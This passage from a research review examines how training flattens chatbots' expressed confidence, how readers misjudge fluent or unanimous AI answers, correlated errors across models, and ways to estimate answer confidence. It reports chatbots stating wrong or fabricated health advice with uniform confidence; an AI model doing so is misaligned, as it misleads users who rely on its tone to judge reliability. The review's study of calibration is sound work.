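Real models seem to change in this direction. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, cite a finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers concentrates a model's probability on the outputs that earned a reward. The probability of an answer then becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right. Written-out reasoning adds to the problem, because once a model has reasoned its way to dehydration, the probability of the word "dehydration" mostly reflects its fit with that reasoning, even if another attempt would have led to poor sleep. Concentrating probability on fewer answers can also raise a model's faithfulness score without giving it any better reason to be sure, because its repeated samples stop differing.

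A chatbot that always says "dehydration" when asked for one cause may still list four when asked for several, so evidence about answer probabilities does not show how often alternatives drop out of a written list. It is also uncertain how far habits from maths problems carry over to advice about headaches, where no checker has the correct answer. Puri and colleagues trained a model to list several diagnoses, which shows that training can also keep alternatives in a chatbot's answers.

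### Lost confidence and lost priority

The evidence that training removes signs of doubt is fairly strong, because models' behaviour changed both when Leng and colleagues changed the reward model and when Shi and colleagues changed the training problems. It is harder to say how much each cause contributes to the uniform tone of a commercial chatbot, which goes through all of this training. If a model has only learned not to express its doubt, the right instruction can bring the doubt back, but an instruction is less likely to help if the model's sampled answers no longer disagree. The *MetaFaith* prompt restored a good deal of the doubt, which suggests that the penalty on hedging accounts for much of the loss.

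There is less evidence that training also stops chatbots from showing which answer matters more. Grading by accuracy ignores stakes, so naming the leak earns 0.02 points on average, however dangerous a leak is. Kalai and colleagues recognise that how serious an error is depends on context, and that overstating how much a lift can carry is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. But their penalties apply only to wrong answers, so a chatbot that left out the leak would lose no points.

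Reward models may also give a poor signal about how to order answers. Fein and colleagues found that the scores of all five reward models depended on the right answer's position in a set of options, with deviations of 2 to 28% between positions. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn an order unrelated to importance.

Format bias is the most plausible reason chatbots fail to show which point matters most, but the published tests do not isolate its effect. A direct test would show raters two replies that list the same four causes and use the same amount of bold type, but one would bold the leak and the other dehydration. If raters were indifferent, preference training would not teach a chatbot where emphasis belongs. The questions developers ask raters may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format bias in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated instruction-following,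 truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately before the scores were averaged. GPT-4 was not asked to rate whether the most urgent point came first.

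## How does uniform confidence affect readers' judgement?

Training removes much of the doubt from a chatbot's wording, and readers usually have only the wording to judge by. How much this loss matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It has high confidence in 75 answers, of which 72 are right, and low confidence in the other 25, of which 8 are right. A reader gains one point for accepting a right answer, loses some points for accepting a wrong one, and scores zero for setting an answer aside. If all the answers sound alike, a reader who doesn't know the subject can do no better than accept all of them or none. Wording that marks the 25 doubtful answers would let the reader accept only the other 75.

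| Points lost per wrong answer accepted | Best score if all answers sound alike | Best score if the wording marks the doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, by accepting all | 69 |
| 3 | 20, by accepting all | 63 |
| 9 | 0, by accepting none | 45 |

The uniform tone does little harm when mistakes are minor, but when they are serious, a careful user gets nothing from answers that would be worth 45 points with different wording. Even these scores assume that the user knows how accurate the chatbot is, and real readers often overestimate its accuracy.

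### What readers believe about an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

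The participants never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations, which typically stated the answer as fact and then gave reasons. In the second, the other 179 read versions that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The table also includes a simulation, based on the second experiment, in which the wording matches the model's confidence.

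| Measure | Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| | Readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE (lower is better) | Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| | Readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

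When the models' explanations used the default wording, readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities distinguished them much better, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also too confident overall. Some of the calibration error may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a larger set of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% would look overconfident, though that estimate was reasonable for ordinary trivia. But PaLM 2's accuracy was almost the same on the full set (51%) as on the chosen questions (50%), and its readers still had the largest calibration error. A general tendency to overrate the models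 would not explain the low AUROC, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

The second experiment used explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers trusted the long explanations most and these bare statements least, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which the researchers treat as moderate evidence of no difference.

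This is probably because readers take fluency and completeness as signs of knowledge. This often works with people, since someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to explain it at length. But a language model can write 115 fluent words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length. They cite a similar finding in peer review, where people found longer reviews more persuasive even when these contained no more information. Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) applies this finding to language models.

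If a chatbot's tone varied with its reliability, readers could correct for their habit of trusting longer answers. A long explanation that opened with "I am not sure" would give them a reason to discount its length. When every answer sounds equally confident, length and polish are among the few differences readers can notice.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Readers do respond to expressions of doubt. In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their actual confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". The longer versions of "not sure" also gave reasons for doubting the answer, which may explain some of this effect.

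To simulate a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that. In these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap in AUROC between readers and models shrank by between a third and two-thirds.

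This improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both still better than with the default wording. A further experiment with 81 people and more varied phrasing gave similar results. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently honest. Someone who did might learn to rely on the phrases more.

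Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not show a non-expert which other answer is right. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose their own and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They also had to choose one of the four options, whereas in everyday life a user who doubts an answer can look it up, ask someone or wait.

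### Fluency and a friendly manner

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. If eloquence raised the ratings, the errors must have lowered them for the two chatbots to score the same, so eloquence made up for the errors without completely hiding them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 participants likewise rated genuine answers as more truthful than ones with invented content.

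A conversational manner can also make false claims more believable. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment, 477 people thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Penn State's account of the experiment, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), reports that people found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made blatant errors such as claiming that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect. Because every participant received false information, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of everything.

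Liao and Sundar also tested whether letting people check the answer would reduce misplaced trust. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer, some could choose to click it, and the rest had none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it, and they may have been more sceptical from the start.

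Other experiments on chatbots' manner have had mixed results. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people agreed more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer. But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) found that a polite chatbot made people modestly better at detecting false answers in a difficult quiz. Warmth, politeness and fluency may therefore have different effects, and none of them is the same as sounding certain.

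### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An AI's answer can also change whether people think they know enough to answer a question themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice would rarely help.

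The table shows how often participants declined. In the first four experiments, those with access to AI chose whether to ask for its advice. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines.

| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 2 | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 3 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
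| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 4 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 5 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the third experiment, access to AI cut accuracy from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, access to AI cut accuracy from 33% to 17%, while confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

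With those payments, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If the confidence ratings are percentages, average confidence among participants with AI was well above that threshold, so answering made sense given what they believed. Participants could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but those with AI lost more than 6 cents per question on average. Those without it lost between 1 and 3 cents, depending on whether the accuracy figure includes questions they declined.

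The payments made people more careful. In the third experiment, participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.44 when no money was at stake. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question. Those with AI declined four times as often as when there were no payments, but still far less often than people without AI.

Help other than fluent chatbot prose can also raise people's confidence in wrong judgements. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Unaided participants had low confidence. With help, participants' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether they judged correctly or wrongly. The model's explanations raised confidence less than the retrieved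 passages did.

### How much of this is due to uniform tone?

Of the experiments on chatbots' style or advice, only Steyvers and colleagues' varied how sure the answers sounded. The Radboud researchers compared eloquent and curt chatbots, Liao and Sundar varied conversational style, and Yazan and colleagues varied warmth. Marcoccia and colleagues compared having advice with having none, so their results do not show how much of the effect came from the advice's tone. If the wrong answers had been hedged, more people might have held back from answering, or the advice might have had the same effect however it was worded.

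Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing whether readers judge answers better when the wording reflects the model's confidence. Across all its ratings, "sure" and "not sure" bore no relation to the model's confidence, and readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. In the ratings where the phrases matched the model's confidence, it was between 0.65 and 0.69. The same people read the same phrases in both cases, so the improvement came from hedging the answers the model was less confident in. With the uniform default wording, the AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, which suggests that randomly placed hedges are no better than none and may be slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of ratings, but it supports the view that uniform wording leaves out information readers could use.

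### From quizzes to everyday questions

Everyday answers can also vary in quality while sounding equally confident. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* describes a test in which chatbots responded to 250 health prompts. The researchers judged 30% of the responses somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots sounded confident throughout and declined to answer only twice.

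Quizzes may still exaggerate the harm. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and a participant in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could lose at most 60 cents. Someone with a real decision to make can check other sources and has more reason to do so. But when Yazan and colleagues gave people fact-checking tools, some always used them and others never did.

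The film questions are also a poor guide to how often advice is wrong in practice. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Following these models' advice would usually improve accuracy, but users would also have more reason to accept an occasional wrong answer if it sounded like the rest.

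In other ways, quizzes may understate the problem. Asking people how likely an answer is to be right encourages them to consider that it might be wrong, and chatbot users are seldom asked. Asking about confidence may also encourage guessing. Participants without AI declined to answer least often in the one film experiment that asked for confidence ratings, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings were the reason.

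### Can readers learn to discount?

Readers might become less overconfident with experience if they regularly found out which answers were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI's advice was right. People who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure nor incentives removed the effect.

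Longer use does not necessarily teach people to recognise an AI's mistakes either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance had fallen by 15.3%. This evidence is indirect because the study measured how well people detect false news without AI, not how well they notice when an AI is wrong.

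Even perfect feedback would have a limited effect if every answer still sounded equally confident. In the example of 100 answers, a user could learn that 80% are right, but not which 25 are doubtful. The subject of a question gives some clue. In the health test, chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, so a user who had learned this could be warier of diet advice.

There is only weak evidence that readers who know the subject judge a chatbot's answers better. For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues found no reliable difference in judgement between people who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic and those who did not. The MIT Media Lab reports that misleading AI explanations sometimes influenced people more when they were confident in their own knowledge.

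## What do people conclude from several answers shown together?

Showing more than one answer is the simplest way to reveal a chatbot's uncertainty. If one answer names the United Kingdom and the next names Germany, at least one is wrong, even if both sound confident. Researchers use agreement between repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence, but here readers compare the answers themselves. This helps only if they notice disagreement, take it as a sign of uncertainty and don't rely too much on agreement.

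### One passage, two or three

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages by an AI, and then answered three questions about them. The researchers had ChatGPT write one passage with the right answer, the United Kingdom, and one with a wrong answer, Germany. They edited the two to match in structure and paraphrased them to make more passages. Some participants read passages that agreed, either all right or all wrong, and others read passages that contradicted each other.

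People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on the questions. The gain in score is small, and it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right. It came from the question about the main answer and one about a related detail. Conflict made no difference on a question about a detail that was the same in every passage. The score also measures more than comprehension, because someone who read only wrong passages and understood them perfectly would still get the main question wrong.

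The clearest effect was on how often people changed their minds. When all the passages agreed on an answer different from the participant's own, 54 of 57 participants adopted it. They included 18 of the 19 people who had been right at first and then read only wrong passages. When three passages split two to one, 38 of the 54 people who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer. Seeing passages disagree made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether or not it was right.

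Two passages worked better than three. Conflict between passages improved scores when people saw two, but had no reliable effect when they saw three. Lee and colleagues then used their data to simulate AIs with accuracies from 50% to 98%. Throughout that range, people did better with two passages than with one, and in most of it they did worse with three. The result for three is the opposite of what arithmetic alone would suggest, because if each passage has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The researchers suspect that people skimmed when given three passages, and that they ignored a right passage when the other two contradicted it. They recommend showing one answer when a model's accuracy is above about 90% and two when it is lower. All of this evidence comes from a single question about Nobel prizes, with 18 people for each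 arrangement of passages.

### Ten responses to the same question

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people ten responses at once. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and how to keep a healthy work-life balance. Each participant saw a single GPT-4 response, ten responses, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each display, they filled in questionnaires on workload, trust in the system and how human it seemed.

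The displays made no statistically significant difference to any of these ratings, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The interviews are more useful because they show how readers can interpret several responses. Only four or five people discussed each question, though, so the interviews can't show how common each interpretation is.

Several participants used agreement between answers to check them. One said that if the main answer about Jupiter stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Participants interpreted disagreement less consistently. One who saw conflicting solutions to the logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another, reading about the lightbulb, took the differences between responses as a sign that the model knew a great deal.

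The puzzle also shows how agreement can mislead. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive has only a sister. The task is to say who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira. A reader who trusted the majority would be wrong, but one who read the reasoning might notice that several responses contradict themselves.

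Participants who asked for advice were more comfortable with answers that varied. One trusted the system more because there was always something to approve of among the responses. That is a poor test of advice, since a reader can use it to confirm almost any preference. But people asking for advice are often right to treat varied answers as a range of options. One response may suggest fixed working hours and another more exercise, and a person can do both. Differences between answers are evidence of error only when the answers are incompatible, and the reader has to work out whether they are.

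What readers believe about chatbots may affect how they treat inconsistency. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 604 people, the machine video, which explained how models generate text, made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses. The inconsistency was within a single response's explanation, so the finding may not apply to separate answers that conflict. Such a video could still help some readers. Lee and colleagues' participants sometimes thought conflicting sources had confused the AI, but a model can give different answers simply because it draws its words at random.

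### Following the majority

With three or more answers, readers can count how many agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how much that count influences them. Participants each judged 50 cases, predicting a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple prediction models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

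In two of the three tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one. In the income task, it rose from about 71% to 74%. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The table covers the groups with three advisers and the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to right advice: unanimous | Switched to right advice: split 2–1 | Kept own right answer against wrong advice: unanimous | Kept own right answer against wrong advice: split 2–1 |
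|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people more willing to keep their own answer, which helped when the majority was wrong and hurt when it was right. When five advisers split four to one, people were still more accurate after reading the advice than before, but not when the advisers split three to two. Readers who see an almost even split learn that the case is doubtful but get little help choosing an answer.

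People also respond to agreement among chatbots in conversation. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee had 127 people discuss a question of fact and a question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. Their opinions moved least when two agents took their side and one opposed them. People in this second group had allies as well as less opposition, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Some participants became suspicious when agents sounded scripted or changed sides without giving a reason, and a few dismissed the agents that supported them as yes-men. They had reason to be suspicious, since all three agents ran on the same model and the researchers had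 decided which side each would take.

Showing more of an AI's workings may change how often people follow it without helping them spot its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared an AI's overall advice with displays that added a separate verdict for each type of input, an explanation, or both. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Across all displays, participants rejected 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice. The richer displays led people to follow the AI more often, but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. With the richest display, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 66.9% of trials, less than the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

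### How much is agreement worth?

Deferring to a unanimous panel makes sense if its members make their mistakes independently. Suppose two chatbots answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on the same question with probability

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one chatbot is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and a correlation of 1 means that whenever one is wrong, the other is too.

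| Correlation of errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree | Share of one chatbot's errors that the other contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

As the correlation rises, the reader sees agreement more often but can learn less from it. The display looks most reassuring in the last row, where the second answer adds no information.

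Several answers from one model are likely to be near the bottom of this table, because they come from the same training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of results, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. A user who judged the two models by their consistency would have trusted GPT-4.1 more, even though its consistent answers were wrong more often.

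A model's repeated answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the subject. When Ding shuffled the options in these multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini still chose option D only about 16% of the time, although D was right in a quarter of cases. A bias like that affects every sample in the same way, so repeating the question doesn't reveal it.

Asking a different company's model should help more, but models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

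Ding found a similar pattern in a small check across companies. Of the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on 10, where chance would predict about five. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which could be chance. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but neither Ding nor Kim and colleagues tested it directly. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since models that answer correctly when the key is wrong will all seem to make the same error.

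Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what such agreement is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k voters have an average error correlation of r, together they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

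independent voters. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Unanimous answers were still more reliable, at 90.9% correct, than majority answers when the models disagreed, at about 63%. But nine independent voters of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. A reader who treats nine matching answers as near-proof would therefore expect far fewer errors than the roughly one in eleven that occurred.

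Newer models also get some of the same questions wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted about 2%, so checking models two at a time would understate the risk that all of them fail. The models may have given different wrong answers, so a user who compared them might still have seen disagreement. In a smaller set of 15 models, errors were almost as correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same provider (0.46 against 0.53 on a mixture of tasks, and 0.38 against 0.40 on harder questions).

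Even when a second company's model makes errors that are less correlated with the first's, the benefit can be small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. This happens because shared errors depend on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation, as in the formula for the two chatbots. Switching to a model that is less similar but also less accurate can therefore leave the reader no better off.

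### Does the first answer have an advantage?

When answers conflict, their order can influence which one the reader believes. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, participants scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on the main question when the first passage was wrong. The question was scored right or wrong, so its standard deviation was at most about 0.5 and the drop was at most about 13 percentage points. The improvement from seeing conflicting passages was about the same size, at 0.24 standard deviations. A developer who shows two answers to make readers more careful could lose much of the benefit by putting the wrong one first.

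This evidence comes from short passages shown side by side, which the researchers assumed people read from left to right. It doesn't show how often people would act on the first item in a list of suggestions. Readers of a list may expect the best answer to come first, as they would in a person's recommendation, or they may stop reading early. To separate these explanations, researchers could show each reader the four headache causes in random order and tell only some readers that the order was random. If the first cause kept its advantage among the readers who were told, expectations about the order could not explain it.

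### Products that show alternatives

According to Swoopes and colleagues, Google's chatbot Bard could return three responses to one prompt, while other chatbots typically gave only one. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini. Three drafts from one model let a user choose the one they prefer, but they are a weak check on facts because they share the model's errors.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe TeamAI, which sends a prompt to several companies' models and shows the outputs side by side for tasks such as creative writing and coding. Users can choose between pieces of creative writing by taste, and programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Someone who asks what is causing a headache can't judge the answers in either way. The summary in Microsoft's Model Council makes it easier to compare two models' reports, but it can't reveal an error that appears in both.

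To make such displays more informative, Lee and colleagues suggest highlighting the differences between answers and showing the two most common answers with the percentage of outputs that gave each. But these percentages can mislead, as they would have with GPT-4.1, which often gave matching answers that were wrong. Lee and Lee suggest telling users when agents rely on the same sources, which would help readers who mistake three matching answers for three separate confirmations.

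Showing several replies is also a poor way to bring a rare danger to the reader's attention. Suppose a chatbot names one cause of the headache in each reply, and names each cause as often as it is to blame. The carbon monoxide leak, which is to blame 2% of the time, would appear at least once in about 6% of sets of three replies and about 18% of sets of ten. When it did appear, usually only one reply would mention it, and a reader who followed the majority would ignore it.

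## How can a system estimate its confidence in each answer?

Software can attach a probability to each answer without further training of the model, so readers don't have to judge how likely each one is by comparing several replies themselves. It can use the probability of the words in an answer, the number of times the model gives that answer across several replies, or a figure the model writes when asked for an estimate. These are different quantities, and none is necessarily the chance that the answer is right.

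### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model's token probabilities work best as a measure of confidence when a single token carries the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and the probability it gave to its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the AUROC was only 0.62.

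In ordinary prose, the product of the token probabilities falls as a sentence gets longer, even if no word in it is doubtful. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.60. Developers can remove the effect of length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but then one doubtful token barely lowers the result. Suppose a twenty-token sentence names a cause of the headache. The token that names the cause has a probability of 0.3, and the other nineteen each have 0.99. The product is 0.25, while the mean is 0.93. If the token that names the cause had a probability of 0.9 instead, the mean would rise only to 0.99.

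The model also splits an answer's probability among its possible phrasings. Nobody can list every phrasing and add up the probabilities, so researchers estimate the total by sampling.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

The system asks the model the same question many times and groups the replies by meaning. It often uses a second, smaller model to check whether two replies imply each other. If they do, they belong in the same group, so "you're dehydrated" and "you haven't drunk enough water" should count as one answer. The system then uses each group's share of the replies as its estimate of confidence in that answer.

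*Semantic entropy* summarises how widely the replies are spread. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual formula, where pₖ is the share of group k:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a chatbot names the main cause of the headache 20 times.

| Answer | Replies | Share (p) | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydration | 11 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Poor sleep | 6 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Caffeine withdrawal | 3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
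| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The entropy is about 0.97 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all the replies agreed and log 3 (1.10) if the three groups were equal, so this model is close to undecided. Some systems rescale the entropy to run from 0 to 1, and the result depends on the maximum they choose. Dividing by log 3 gives 0.89. *HalluScan* divides by the logarithm of the number of replies, which gives 0.33 for the same 20 replies.

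Entropy describes the question as a whole, so a system can use it to decide when to warn the user or decline to answer. To mark individual answers, the system needs each answer's share, which 20 replies estimate only roughly. Dehydration's share of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.11, so the model's long-run share for it could easily be 0.4 or 0.7. The carbon monoxide leak does not appear in the table because an answer that rare usually doesn't come up in 20 replies.

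The method can also check individual claims in a long response. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares each claim with 25 other replies to the same prompt, sorts the replies by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of the three shares. A system that used this score would also need to check which group was largest, because the entropy is zero whether all 25 replies support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

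In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models of many sizes to see how well the shares match accuracy. They drew 50 replies per question and took the largest group's share as the confidence. Models with only pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models trained further on instructions and feedback were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

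Even purely pretrained models were less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step on maths problems. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining can lower the probability of an overrated answer only if the model can predict, from the question alone, which answers it will give. That is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but the answer to a long maths problem depends on working that the model has not yet written. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict each model's spread of answers before it wrote anything. Models were better calibrated when their add-ons predicted more accurately.

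Sampling can also miss information that a model has. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to produce one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. In 200 calls it produced the first option every time, but when they asked for the probabilities it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. The prompt contained those figures, so their test on 100 opinion-poll questions is more informative. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different respondents, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real poll results. When it estimated the percentages directly, in one call, the equivalent figure was 22%. Jang and colleagues studied opinions rather than the chance of being right, but their results are a reason to ask the model for its estimate as well as counting its replies.

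### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Kumaran and colleagues used a two-step version, in which they showed the model its earlier answer and had it choose one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In both versions, the confidence is text that the model generates, not a readout of its token probabilities.

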